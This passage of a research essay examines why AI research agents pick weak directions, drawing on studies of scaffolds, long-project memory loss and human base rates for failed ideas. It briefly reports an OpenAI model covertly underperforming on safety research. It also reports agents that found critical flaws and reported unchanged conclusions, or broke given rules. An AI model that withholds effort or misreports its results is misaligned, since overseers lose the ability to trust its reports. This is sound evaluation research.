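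The required 48 hours of exploration didn't help much either. The rule delayed the writing but couldn't make an agent spend the time looking for alternatives. The TabPFN agent explored into the second day, yet it committed to its main finding about 40 hours earlier than planned. A shortage of time therefore can't explain the early commitment, though the agents might have done better with a procedure for using the time.

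After the pilots, the team also gave Claude Fable 5 the results, the full logs and OpenClaw's documentation, and asked it to edit the scaffold to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 gave too much weight to a single example and swapped rules throughout the scaffold without fixing the underlying problems. One failed attempt doesn't show that the scaffold couldn't be fixed, and Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's AI research may have held it back. But the mistake resembles the research agents' habit of drawing large conclusions from one small test. Evaluators can't yet rely on one model to design the planning procedure that another lacks.

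### Room to think in TasteVal

TasteVal's design could understate a model's taste, because the Researcher never sees the code and learns about each experiment mainly from a report. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 act as both Researcher and Coder in Claude Code. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder. The single agent trained about three times as many models but scored its work half as often, and its runs cost $101 on average instead of $190.

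The ratio of the two multipliers is 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.67. Dividing the work could therefore reduce the model's multiplier by up to about 31%, but a much larger reduction is unlikely. The comparison can't reveal a weakness that both setups share, such as too little thinking between experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn's test of longer thinking with Opus 5.0 addresses that weakness. They changed the scaffold so that after launching an experiment, the model could not go idle until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had ended. With this change, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. It also searched the literature much more widely and cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, up from 1.25 in the standard scaffold. Opus 5.0 was evidently capable of these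 careful research habits but mostly didn't show them until the software stopped it from idling.

At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.0 months, the resulting 38% gain in the compute multiplier is worth

3.0 × log₂ 1.38 ≈ 1.4 months

of progress in models. The true effect could be nothing, but it is unlikely to be much more than a doubling. A lack of thinking time between experiments is thus a plausible cause of somewhat lower scores, but not of a very large deficit on this kind of task.

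The reasoning effort setting seems to matter more. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. It would have looked clearly worse than the best experts if tested only at low effort, and about level with them at maximum. TasteVal's main results largely avoid this problem because nearly every model ran at its highest setting. Effort can also fall for reasons that no setting controls. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI model did worse on some safety research without disclosing it, so weak results can reflect withheld effort.

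### Scaffolds and the variety of ideas

A scaffold can also affect which ideas an agent has in the first place. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench by six models in different scaffolds. They looked at the first ideas in each run, at most five, and recorded what type of machine-learning model the agent planned to train. They measured variety by entropy,

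H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of ideas that use type i. Five ideas of one type have an entropy of 0 bits, and five ideas of five different types have an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

The range of ideas that OpenAI's o3 proposed depended on the scaffold. In AIDE, 70% of its first ideas used one of two model types, decision trees or convolutional neural networks. In AIRA-Greedy, which Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, the four most common types together made up 68%. AIRA-Greedy's prompts include a reminder of the model's earlier drafts and instructions to try something different each time, starting with a simple idea and moving to more complex ones.

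Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested whether variety matters by removing these prompts and telling agents running on DeepSeek R1 to produce similar ideas. On 22 tasks, the share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% in AIRA-Greedy and from 47.0% to 38.6% in a related scaffold.

About half of that loss came from two competitions in which the agents kept choosing the same language model, T5, and failing to make it work. In those competitions, variety mainly protected the agents from their own weak execution. Everything else, including better exploration, accounts for perhaps 3 or 4 percentage points. The experiment also shows only that reducing variety does harm, not that adding more than usual would help. Across all the runs, agents with more varied ideas won more medals, but the stronger models also had more varied ideas, so the correlation doesn't show whether more variety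 would help.

Better ideas may not help an agent that executes badly. When *MLRC-Bench* (2025) gave agents ideas from people or from another AI system, the agents' results did not consistently improve. Current agents execute much better, so the quality of their ideas probably matters more now.

Scaffolds can also make research proposals more original. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) describes a procedure that builds proposals from concepts in earlier papers. The methods in these proposals were more novel than those a model proposed in response to a single prompt, but not significantly more novel than those from an existing idea-generating agent.

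There may be a limit to what software can add. *AI for Auto-Research* cites evidence that models' ideas cluster in narrow areas, and suggests that adding more agents may not solve this. In Kanke's study, for instance, the teams of agents began with the same check as the agents working alone.

### Making an agent change course

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much pressure it takes to make an agent try something new. Their agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, had ten attempts to pick 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. A fixed program trained the model on each selection and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. The model scored 31.9 on average when trained on random selections, and 37.1 when trained on the whole pool.

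With no guidance, the agent ran the experiments reliably but mostly adjusted how many examples came from each source. Kang and colleagues then tried four kinds of guidance, with three sessions for each:

| Guidance | Attempts with a new type of approach | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Optional list of strategies | 43% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Optional summaries of papers | 38% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
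| Must justify each change with evidence | 34% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Must adapt a published method each time | 67% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

Optional advice changed the agent's plans more than its experiments. The agent would name a sophisticated strategy and then run a simpler version of it, such as another change in the proportions. Being unaware of alternatives therefore doesn't fully explain the agent's narrowness. Only the rule about adapting published methods made it try new approaches most of the time, and one session under that rule produced the best result of all.

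However, that rule added only 0.3 points on average, which could easily be chance, since scores in the sessions that used it had a standard deviation of 0.8. The requirement to cite evidence raised the share of attempts backed by concrete evidence from 57% to 91% but lowered the mean score, so an agent can evidently give better reasons for its choices without making better choices.

Larger gains have come from clearing an agent's conversation history. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent often get stuck at very different scores, and that much more computing doesn't close the difference. They periodically split a run into parallel copies, each with all the files so far but none of the conversation. After a fixed period, the agent continued from the highest-scoring copy.

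On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this raised the average score by 66.0% over a single run and by 44.4% over the best of several independent runs with equal computing. The second comparison matters because an agent with more attempts has more chances to get lucky. *ReCreate* (2026) is harder to interpret for that reason. GPT-4o solved 147 of 300 software problems in its best scaffold and 184 in at least one of five scaffolds, but five attempts in the same scaffold would probably also have solved more problems than a single attempt.

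The experiment by Cai and colleagues is good evidence that scaffolds limit agents, since the same model found better solutions once the software changed how it searched. A plateau in one run therefore doesn't show the limit of what a model can do. However, the method needs a score to choose between the copies, and the questions in the shadow evaluations had none. AI reviews might be used instead, but the agents' own reviewers were too lenient in those evaluations, and nobody knows whether they could have identified the more promising of two weak projects.

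### Whether needing a schedule is a lack of skill

Someone who believes in the gap can reply that a researcher who plans only when somebody else imposes a schedule lacks part of the skill. Deciding when to read, when to give up on an approach and when to start over is itself a choice of direction. The agents in the shadow evaluations had the tools, money and time to do all of this. The agent in the data-selection experiments had a list of other strategies but mostly kept adjusting proportions.

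This reply is partly right, but it holds agents to a stricter standard than people usually apply to each other. Supervisors demand plans from human researchers, and colleagues question those plans at meetings. If scheduled reading time counts as outside help, TasteVal's experts had it too, because Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read the literature first. The standard scaffold set aside no such time for the models.

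The agent deserves less credit when the rules imposed on it contain guidance about the specific problem. An instruction to clear the chat every few hours contains none. Someone can write it once and use it for every project, and the agent still has to come up with every idea. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, by contrast, people supplied some of the judgement by giving each agent a starting direction for its specific problem. The rule that an agent must adapt a published method falls between these cases, because the agent picks the method but a person has already decided that it should borrow one.

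Whether a poor scaffold counts as measurement error therefore depends on the definition of D, the agent's standing in direction choice. If D describes a model that has to organise its own work, its need for a schedule is part of the true gap. If D describes the best a model can do with general-purpose software, a scaffold without a schedule makes measured D too low. The second definition is more useful for predicting what a company could do with agents, since the company can write the schedule into its software.

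Training might also teach a model to do for itself what an outside schedule does, as *DCAS* recommends. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a small model practised simulated household tasks with guidance that another model kept adapting to its failures. Tested without the guidance, it succeeded 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a model trained without any. Fixed guidance lowered the figure to 78.6%, so a badly chosen schedule can do harm. These tasks are far simpler than research. In work closer to research, *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trained a small model to suggest ideas to a separate coding agent on MLE-bench, which raised the average score from 53.2 to 58.4.

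A much better scaffold might not narrow the gap between how well agents execute research and how well they choose it, because it could improve both equally. Most of the measured gains from better scaffolds also come from tasks with a clear score, where agents already do well.

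## Whether losing track of long projects is mistaken for poor judgement

Even in a good scaffold, an agent has to keep track of a project for days. If it can't, it may end up with a poor direction without making any obviously bad choice. Suppose an agent shelves a promising idea on Monday because its dataset is too small, planning to return to it when a larger one has downloaded. On Tuesday the scaffold shortens the history, leaving only a note that the idea failed. On Wednesday the agent picks the better of its two remaining ideas. Each choice was sensible given what the agent could see, but an expert who reads the final paper will wonder why the agent never tested the best idea properly.

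An agent can also drift from its goal without forgetting any particular fact. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and, through a series of steps that each looked reasonable, ends up comparing prompts on benchmarks. It argues that reminding the agent of its original goal may not help by then, because everything in its context already reflects the weaker one.

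### How an agent loses track

An agent's context window fills up long before a project ends. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found that irrelevant program output often took up much of the window. An agent keeps a whole log in its context, where a person would remember only the important line. As the runs went on, the agents made more faulty tool calls and made things up more often.

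The summaries that replace older history can leave out important information. ResearchGym's summary prompt covers what the agent has finished, what approach it proposes, what it has observed and what it would do next. It doesn't cover which alternatives the agent set aside or why, so a summary can easily omit these details.

Summaries can also fail. *T1* (2026), which describes how to train agents for long command-line tasks, reports that mismatched length settings in one campaign caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail. The software then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Someone who saw only their actions might have thought these agents lacked ideas.

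Small error rates also compound. If an agent carries out each step of a plan correctly 99% of the time, and nothing repairs its mistakes, the chance that a 100-step plan survives intact is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

For a 1,000-step plan, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Agents do better than this at engineering. Those in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments and finished the work, so they must be fixing most of their mistakes. If an agent fixes nine errors in ten, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step, and the 100-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time.

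Losing track of a long project would hurt direction choice more than execution, perhaps because an agent can only fix mistakes it notices. A crashed program produces an error message, but nothing alerts the agent when it forgets an instruction or when a good idea drops out of its notes, so it carries on. An agent that is equally good at executing and choosing a direction at each step could therefore look much worse at choosing after six days.

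### Five papers without their methods

Garikaparthi and colleagues took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring programs and the older methods that the paper had improved on. An agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones. The topics ranged from splitting materials-science text into tokens to explaining a model's predictions about time series.

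An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model calls per attempt. It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful attempt, on time series, also beat the paper's own method, scoring 0.589 against 0.463.

Losing track could explain some of the failures that Garikaparthi and colleagues list much better than others:

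| Failure | Could losing track explain it? |
|---|---|
| Keeping no reliable record of which experiments had run or failed | Yes |
| Losing important details when the history was summarised | Yes |
| Starting expensive runs too early and leaving no time for scoring | Partly |
| Patching the first approach that ran instead of trying others | Partly |
| Adjusting settings when the approach needed rethinking | Partly |
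| Changing several things at once, so that results were not comparable | Probably not |
| Trusting a method without first reproducing the baseline | Probably not |

Scores mostly stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues think this fits an agent that loses track as its history grows, but it also fits one that has run out of ideas. When they gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, most of the extra time went into retries, and the results did not improve.

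Some of the details suggest errors of judgement rather than memory. In one run, Claude Code was training a model when the log file stopped changing at 12:57. The agent checked the file at least six times that evening and remarked that the timestamp was stuck. The training had crashed, but the agent decided that the output was probably just delayed and kept waiting.

The agents' ideas were also very similar from one run to the next. One task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs on this task, every method followed the same recipe under a different name. Separate runs share no history, so losing track of earlier work can't explain why they all began with the same recipe. The agents may have taken it from the baseline code, which they could all read.

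To separate ideas from execution, Garikaparthi and colleagues told an agent the core idea of each missing method. The agent still didn't beat the baselines, and they concluded that execution limited it more than ideas did. On a reinforcement-learning task, for example, the agent understood the hint and planned the right kind of data generator, but the generator never produced data.

However, they report only one hinted result per task. The hinted results averaged 53% of the original papers' scores, counting a failed submission as zero, compared with 39% for ordinary runs and 76% for the best of three. The hinted agent did better than the average ordinary run on three tasks and worse on two. There are too few runs to tell whether the hint helped a lot or not at all.

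Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. Both handled long histories better but ran into similar bottlenecks. This is some evidence that memory was not the main problem, though each agent had only one run per task.

### Four attempts to write a paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take an idea to a finished paper with little human help. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, plans and evaluation, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. All of them worked from a shared folder.

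Three of the four attempts failed. One was about cooperation between game-playing agents that had never met, and two were about world models, which predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions. The fourth, on detecting prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue for AI-written research that accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

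Several of the problems were clearly failures of memory. The coding agent made up experimental settings instead of looking them up in the plan, and it passed the wrong inputs to functions it had written earlier. When it drafted the paper, it did not consult the earliest files, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no explanation of why they were run. Trehan and Chopra added a shared settings file and a log of each session, which helped until the logs grew long.

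The failures of taste mostly appeared in the experimental designs. One of the world-model experiments used a test environment so easy that the new method and the baseline both avoided every disaster, so the result couldn't show which was better. It also used a single random seed. The other experiment's plan had the system learn from fixed recordings, although the baseline it built on has to learn by interacting with its environment. Agents chose these designs near the start of a project, when they had little to keep track of. Trehan and Chopra list memory as a main problem only for the attempt that succeeded.

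One change of direction is harder to classify. The first world-model project was supposed to combine a world model with a search through possible futures. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of its steps, and Claude Code replaced the search with a simpler standard method. The agent wrote that its new version kept the project's core idea of training the planner and the world model together, so it apparently remembered the plan and misjudged which part mattered, though the change can look like forgetting the goal.

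The study covers four ideas and uses models from 2025. People ended most of the failing experiments, so some agents might have recovered if left to continue. Trehan and Chopra identified the failures by observation and did not count them. Still, in their online summary of *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, they list long-horizon coherence and research taste as separate problems, and the examples support the distinction.

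### Newer models that notice a problem and carry on

Models from 2026 also fail at open-ended research, often when they already have the information they need. Fei and colleagues examined 800 runs, including some by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported the same conclusion anyway. The runs averaged only 92 steps, and the review came at the end, so the agent had little time to forget what it had just written.

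In one run, an agent had to recover hidden physical quantities in six problems, and its score was the average of the six results. One result was far below the others, at −12.1. The agent named it as the main problem, made one unsuccessful attempt to fix it and blamed a lack of data. It then spent the rest of its budget raising a result that was already good from 0.38 to 0.79, which improved the average by

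(0.79 − 0.38) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07.

Raising the worst result by half a point would have done more. The agent may have been right about the data, but it never went back to check.

People who inspected 64 of the 105 submissions to *Into the Unknown* similarly found that agents recognised that they had not met a requirement, then documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution.

Forgetting is a poor explanation for these cases. Fei and colleagues suggest that the software could partly compensate by rejecting a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. They don't think this would help an agent that never considers a second hypothesis, because the software would have nothing to compare with the first. They did not test either prediction. They are also less confident in their labels for shallow reasoning and failure to change plans than in their other labels.

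### The coauthors' dispute

Kirgis and colleagues disagree about why the agents in their shadow evaluations wrote weak papers. Some blame a lack of creativity, some blame poor judgement or faulty reasoning, and others blame "epistemic lock-in", in which an early conclusion shapes how the agent treats everything that follows. They chose the phrase "creative problem solving" because it describes what the task required without settling what went wrong inside the agent.

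The timing suggests that poor judgement is at least part of the explanation. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, based on tests that were too small. At that point they had much less history to lose track of or become attached to than they would later.

Lock-in fits the next five days better, because neither agent fundamentally changed its approach again even though its drafts kept getting negative reviews. A general lack of creativity fits less well, because the experts liked the agents' first hypotheses. But an agent might start with good ideas and still be unable to invent a way around a specific failure.

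Kirgis and colleagues say the agents broke the rules about page limits and exploration time partly because their history had been shortened. But forgotten instructions can't explain most of the other failures, which happened again in the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it received its instructions at every turn.

The restarts forced by the OpenClaw bug are also a crude test of lock-in, because each new session began from the project files and a short note about the error. If the old conversation alone had kept agents on the same approach, some restarts should have led to a fundamentally new one, but none did after the first ten hours. However, the project files still contained the agent's own plan and conclusions, which may have kept the new session on the same approach.

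### Putting the decision to a fresh copy

A better test would save a project at the moment of an important decision and put the same decision to a fresh copy of the model. The copy would get a clean summary of the question, the remaining time and money, and each experiment's data and result, but not the earlier agent's conclusions. A second fresh copy could also receive several experts' ideas to choose from. The competing explanations predict different results:

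| Explanation | Fresh copy with a clean summary | Fresh copy that also gets experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track or locked in | Chooses better than the original agent | Chooses well |
| Lack of creativity | Does little better | Chooses well |
| Lack of judgement | Does little better | Still chooses badly |

One could tell forgetting from lock-in by reminding the original agent of the facts it had lost. If its choice then improves, it had forgotten them. If its choice improves only after a fresh start, its own history was keeping it from choosing better.

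Experts could face the same decision with the same summary. Let H be the share of good decisions the experts make, F the fresh copy's share and O the original agent's share. Then

H − O = (H − F) + (F − O).

The first difference on the right measures judgement, including creativity, and the second measures how much the long project worsens the agent's choices. If the experts chose well 70% of the time, the fresh copy 50% and the original agent 30%, each difference would account for half of the 40-point shortfall. The original agent could also choose better than the fresh copy, making F − O negative, because a long history contains useful details that a summary leaves out.

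The hard part is writing the summary. An agent might write that no signal inside the model works, when in fact six signals failed on small datasets, passing its mistake on to the copy. A person who knows how the project ended might reveal the answer. A fixed template could reduce both risks. *Traverse* (2026), a system for long web searches, uses such a template when its agent decides to clear its context and restart from its own notes.

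Nobody seems to have published this test for the direction of a single research project. The shadow evaluations came close, with a reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer identified the papers as weak, but nobody asked it what to do next.

*When to Forget* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the right method on other kinds of long task. The researchers restart an agent from the same state with a record of an earlier failure kept, shortened or removed, and compare the results. In one case, they replaced the record with the same summary at two points in a task. The early replacement made the agent fail, but the later one saved money without causing failure. A fresh-copy test at only one point in a project could therefore mislead, so evaluators would need to repeat it at several points.

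*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that kept their full session history through a series of related machine-learning tasks with agents that started each task afresh. Most tasks had a 30-minute limit. The agents with a history led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly worse with their history than without it, although most comparisons used only one pair of runs.

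Qin and colleagues also gave fresh agents written notes from earlier tasks. Compared with notes from unrelated tasks, relevant notes gave Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol better first solutions but made their search less efficient overall. In one case, very specific notes kept Sonnet 4.6 using a weaker type of model. Evidently, a clean summary can also cause lock-in. But these agents carried over notes from only a few short tasks, and every task had a score, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for six days on an open question.

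Another approach is to make early commitments easier to undo. *DeepRewind* (2026) adds software to an agent that researches questions and writes reports. The software records which conclusions depend on which evidence, so that when a source turns out to be wrong, the agent can withdraw only the conclusions that relied on it. This cut premature commitments by 59.1%, but the share of relevant insights in the reports rose by only 3.6 percentage points. On that kind of task, committing too early seems to have been a common fault but not the main limit on quality.

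### What short tests leave open

Losing track can't explain why most models scored near chance on TASTE, which gave them almost nothing to keep track of. But on TASTE the models chose between two written proposals, while the agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong in deciding what a negative result meant and whether to keep going. A model could be fairly good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

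TasteVal comes closer. The best models beat its experts in runs that can last five days, so a long project evidently doesn't have to ruin a model's choices. But TasteVal makes it easier to keep track of the project by sending the model short reports and a score.

The missing test would be easy to try on the Personas project, since Kirgis and colleagues have published its logs. Someone could give a fresh copy of Opus 4.8 the facts as they stood when the agent ended its exploration, with 115 hours left before the original deadline, and ask what it would do next.

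## How often human research ideas fail

Good researchers try many ideas that don't work, so an agent's failed ideas are evidence of poor judgement only if human researchers' ideas fail less often.

The human failure rate is hard to see because papers mostly report ideas that worked. A researcher might try ten ideas, give up on nine within a few weeks and publish the tenth. A reader of the paper sees only the tenth, whereas an evaluator who follows an agent sees every idea it tries, including the failures. The human papers in the shadow evaluations had already been selected in this way, and nobody counted the projects that the same researchers had abandoned.

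No laboratory seems to have published a list of every machine-learning project it started and what became of each. Such a list would show how often good researchers fail. The available figures describe other populations, so they give only a rough idea.

### Published methods that stop working

Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, usually in papers that report an improvement. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than forty of them in one codebase and compared each with a standard 223-million-parameter model. They used the same training settings throughout and kept either model size or computation about equal.

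Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase Narang and colleagues used. Mistakes in reimplementing the changes probably don't explain the failures. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times to see how much its average score on 12 tests varied by chance. Six changes raised the score by more than twice the standard deviation of those runs, six lowered it by as much, and seven fell in between. Only two of the improvements remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. One raised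 the average score by 0.9 percentage points, and the other made training fail at 3 billion parameters.

Two successes out of 19 is about 11%, and one out of 19 is about 5%. Each of these ideas had already been reported to produce a gain, so the success rate for everything researchers tried, including what they never published, should be lower.

But the re-tests were also strict, because neither team tuned the training settings for each method. A method that needs its own settings could fail them and still be useful. Zhao and colleagues picked their 19 changes to cover different parts of the model rather than at random, and three training runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary by chance. The 11% is therefore the share of selected published changes that clearly improved another team's model without tuning, which is a harder test than most researchers set for their own ideas.

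In some fields, much of the published progress came from unfair comparisons. In metric learning, which trains a model to place similar items close together, papers over four years had claimed large advances, often more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that one widely cited paper had used a stronger network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network scored 43.5% on a test of matching pictures of cars, compared with 33.9% for the competitors' network.

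Most of the papers also chose their settings by looking at the test results. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and tuned each one on data separate from the test set, most methods did about equally well. They called the real improvement over the years "marginal at best". They don't say what share of methods failed, so their study doesn't give a base rate. But it shows that researchers inflate their published success rate by tuning on test data, which evaluators now check for in agents.

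### Companies that record every attempt

Large internet companies know how often their ideas fail because they test thousands of them and keep the results. In an online experiment, or A/B test, a company shows a change to some of its users and compares their behaviour with that of users who see the old version. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected published estimates of the share of ideas that improved the measure the company cared about:

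| Company or product | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Bing | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% |
| Airbnb search | 8% |

According to Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016), about a third of ideas at Microsoft had no significant effect and another third made things worse, even though teams build these changes because they expect them to help.

Kohavi and colleagues call the rates ballpark figures because companies count successes in different ways. A new layout for a search page is also very different from a research idea. An online test takes little work, so a company can try ideas that are unlikely to succeed, while a researcher facing months of work has more reason to screen ideas first. That screening would make research ideas succeed more often, but research ideas are usually more ambitious, which would make them fail more often. Still, the figures show that skilled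 people with strong incentives can be wrong about most of their own ideas.

When few ideas work, an apparent success is also less trustworthy. Let s be the share of ideas that really work, w the chance that a test detects one that does (its power), and a the chance that a useless idea looks like an improvement. The share of apparent successes that are false is then

a(1 − s) ÷ [a(1 − s) + ws].

If 10% of ideas work, and a test has a false positive rate of 2.5% and 80% power, 22% of the apparent successes are false. At 20% power, 53% are false. Small experiments tend to have low power, so researchers who run them and publish the winners will report many gains that others can't reproduce. This may be part of what happened with the Transformer changes.

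### Carrying out ideas regardless of the result

Si and colleagues at Stanford have produced the closest thing to an unselected record of AI research. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing each proposed a new way of prompting language models to do better on a topic such as coding, mathematics or safety. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked those to choose its best.

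A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide who had written them. 79 experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10. The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were closer, at 4.85 for the agent's ideas and 4.68 for the researchers'.

The researchers did not submit their best ideas. They spent an average of 5.5 hours on the ideas they submitted, and 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot. On average, they ranked these ideas in about the top 43% compared with ideas they had worked on. This makes the agent's result in the novelty comparison less impressive, but it makes the ideas more useful for estimating a base rate, which should cover ordinary ideas as well as the best ones.

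In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the agent's. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received an idea at random, so nobody could pick the most promising one. They could adjust details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote a short paper whatever the result. Fifty-eight experts, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

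| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63 points, but their scores on the other criteria hardly changed. The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every criterion, significantly more than the human ideas, which erased their advantage. They ended up scoring lower than the human ideas on all four criteria, but none of those differences is significant when each idea is treated as a single data point. The experiment shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but it only suggests that the human ideas were better.

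Reviewers who read a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One said that if it didn't, "a paper might not even exist". Later reviewers could see the results, for instance that one AI-written method did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and weak experimental designs. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one, but excluding those projects did not change the conclusions.

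The scores before execution barely predicted the scores afterwards. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. If experts can't tell from a proposal which ideas will turn out well, an agent that can't either is not obviously worse than they are at choosing ideas.

The final score of the human ideas is the closest thing to a base rate for failure. On the reviewers' scale, 4 means rejection from a major AI conference and 6 means just good enough to accept. So an ordinary expert idea was rated a reject after about a hundred hours of competent work.

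The published figures also suggest, as a rough estimate, that at most about 10% of the human projects and about 4% of the AI projects would pass with an average score of 6 or higher. This assumes that the averages follow a bell curve. They should vary no more than individual reviews, which had a standard deviation of 1.59 for the human projects. Si and colleagues published eight randomly chosen projects, three from people and five from the agent, and none averaged 6. The highest average was 5.3, for a human idea.

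Real projects probably do better than this, because researchers who discover a problem partway through usually change the method, which the participants could not do. Several participants later turned their projects into paper submissions, so a low score did not always lead people to abandon an idea. The study also covers only prompting methods that one person could test within three months. Dropout probably did not remove many failures from the results, since only one of the 23 people who left did so because of the idea.

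### Success rates and ambition

The agent in those two studies ran on a model from 2024. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had newer models propose hundreds of ideas, used software to carry them out, and showed the models the results before the next round. On the first task, training a small model to solve mathematics problems, this search raised the score from 48.0% to 69.4%, while the best student in a Stanford graduate class had reached 68.8%. On the second, a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, it cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with 2.1 minutes for the best human entry.

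Neither comparison measures how often an idea works. The search could try 50 or 80 ideas per round and keep the best, so it could win even if very few of them worked. The human record came from a public contest whose entrants had also tried many things that failed.

Si and colleagues then trained a model to propose ideas, using the experimental results as its reward. Its average idea improved but its best idea did not, because the model converged on a few simple changes that were easy to carry out. A higher success rate therefore doesn't always mean better taste, since it can come from attempting only safe ideas. In Kanke's experiment, for instance, only 73 of the 194 agent proposals that passed the audit were non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. A human base rate would need the same breakdown, because without it a cautious agent could appear to have better taste than an ambitious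 researcher.

### Inventions by models and by experts

Another common complaint is that agents only recombine what people have already published. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas in TasteVal by sorting 540 solutions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. Claude Fable 5.0 did the sorting and could search the web for earlier work. The experts' solutions went through the same process:

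| Class | Meaning | Share of experts' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published parts in a new way, each used much as published | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published part | 8% |
| Invented | Has at least one part that does not exist in the literature | 0% |

None of the 540 model solutions counted as invented either. A search through about 1,600 experiments from the models' best runs, including failed ones, also found no inventions. Runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 mostly produced tuned solutions, while better runs mostly produced composed ones, as the experts did. Modified solutions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol.

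A lack of invention therefore doesn't distinguish agents from people on these tasks, though it may on others. There were only 24 experts. If each submitted one solution and 10% of expert solutions were inventions, there would be about an 8% chance (0.9^24) of seeing none. An expert might also have tried something new and dropped it before the final submission. Combining methods that already work is probably the sensible choice for anyone with 40 hours of computing and a score to improve.

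### How little two failures prove

Suppose that 10% of good researchers' ideas succeed, which is in line with several of the figures above. An agent exactly as good as those researchers would then fail twice in two attempts with probability

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

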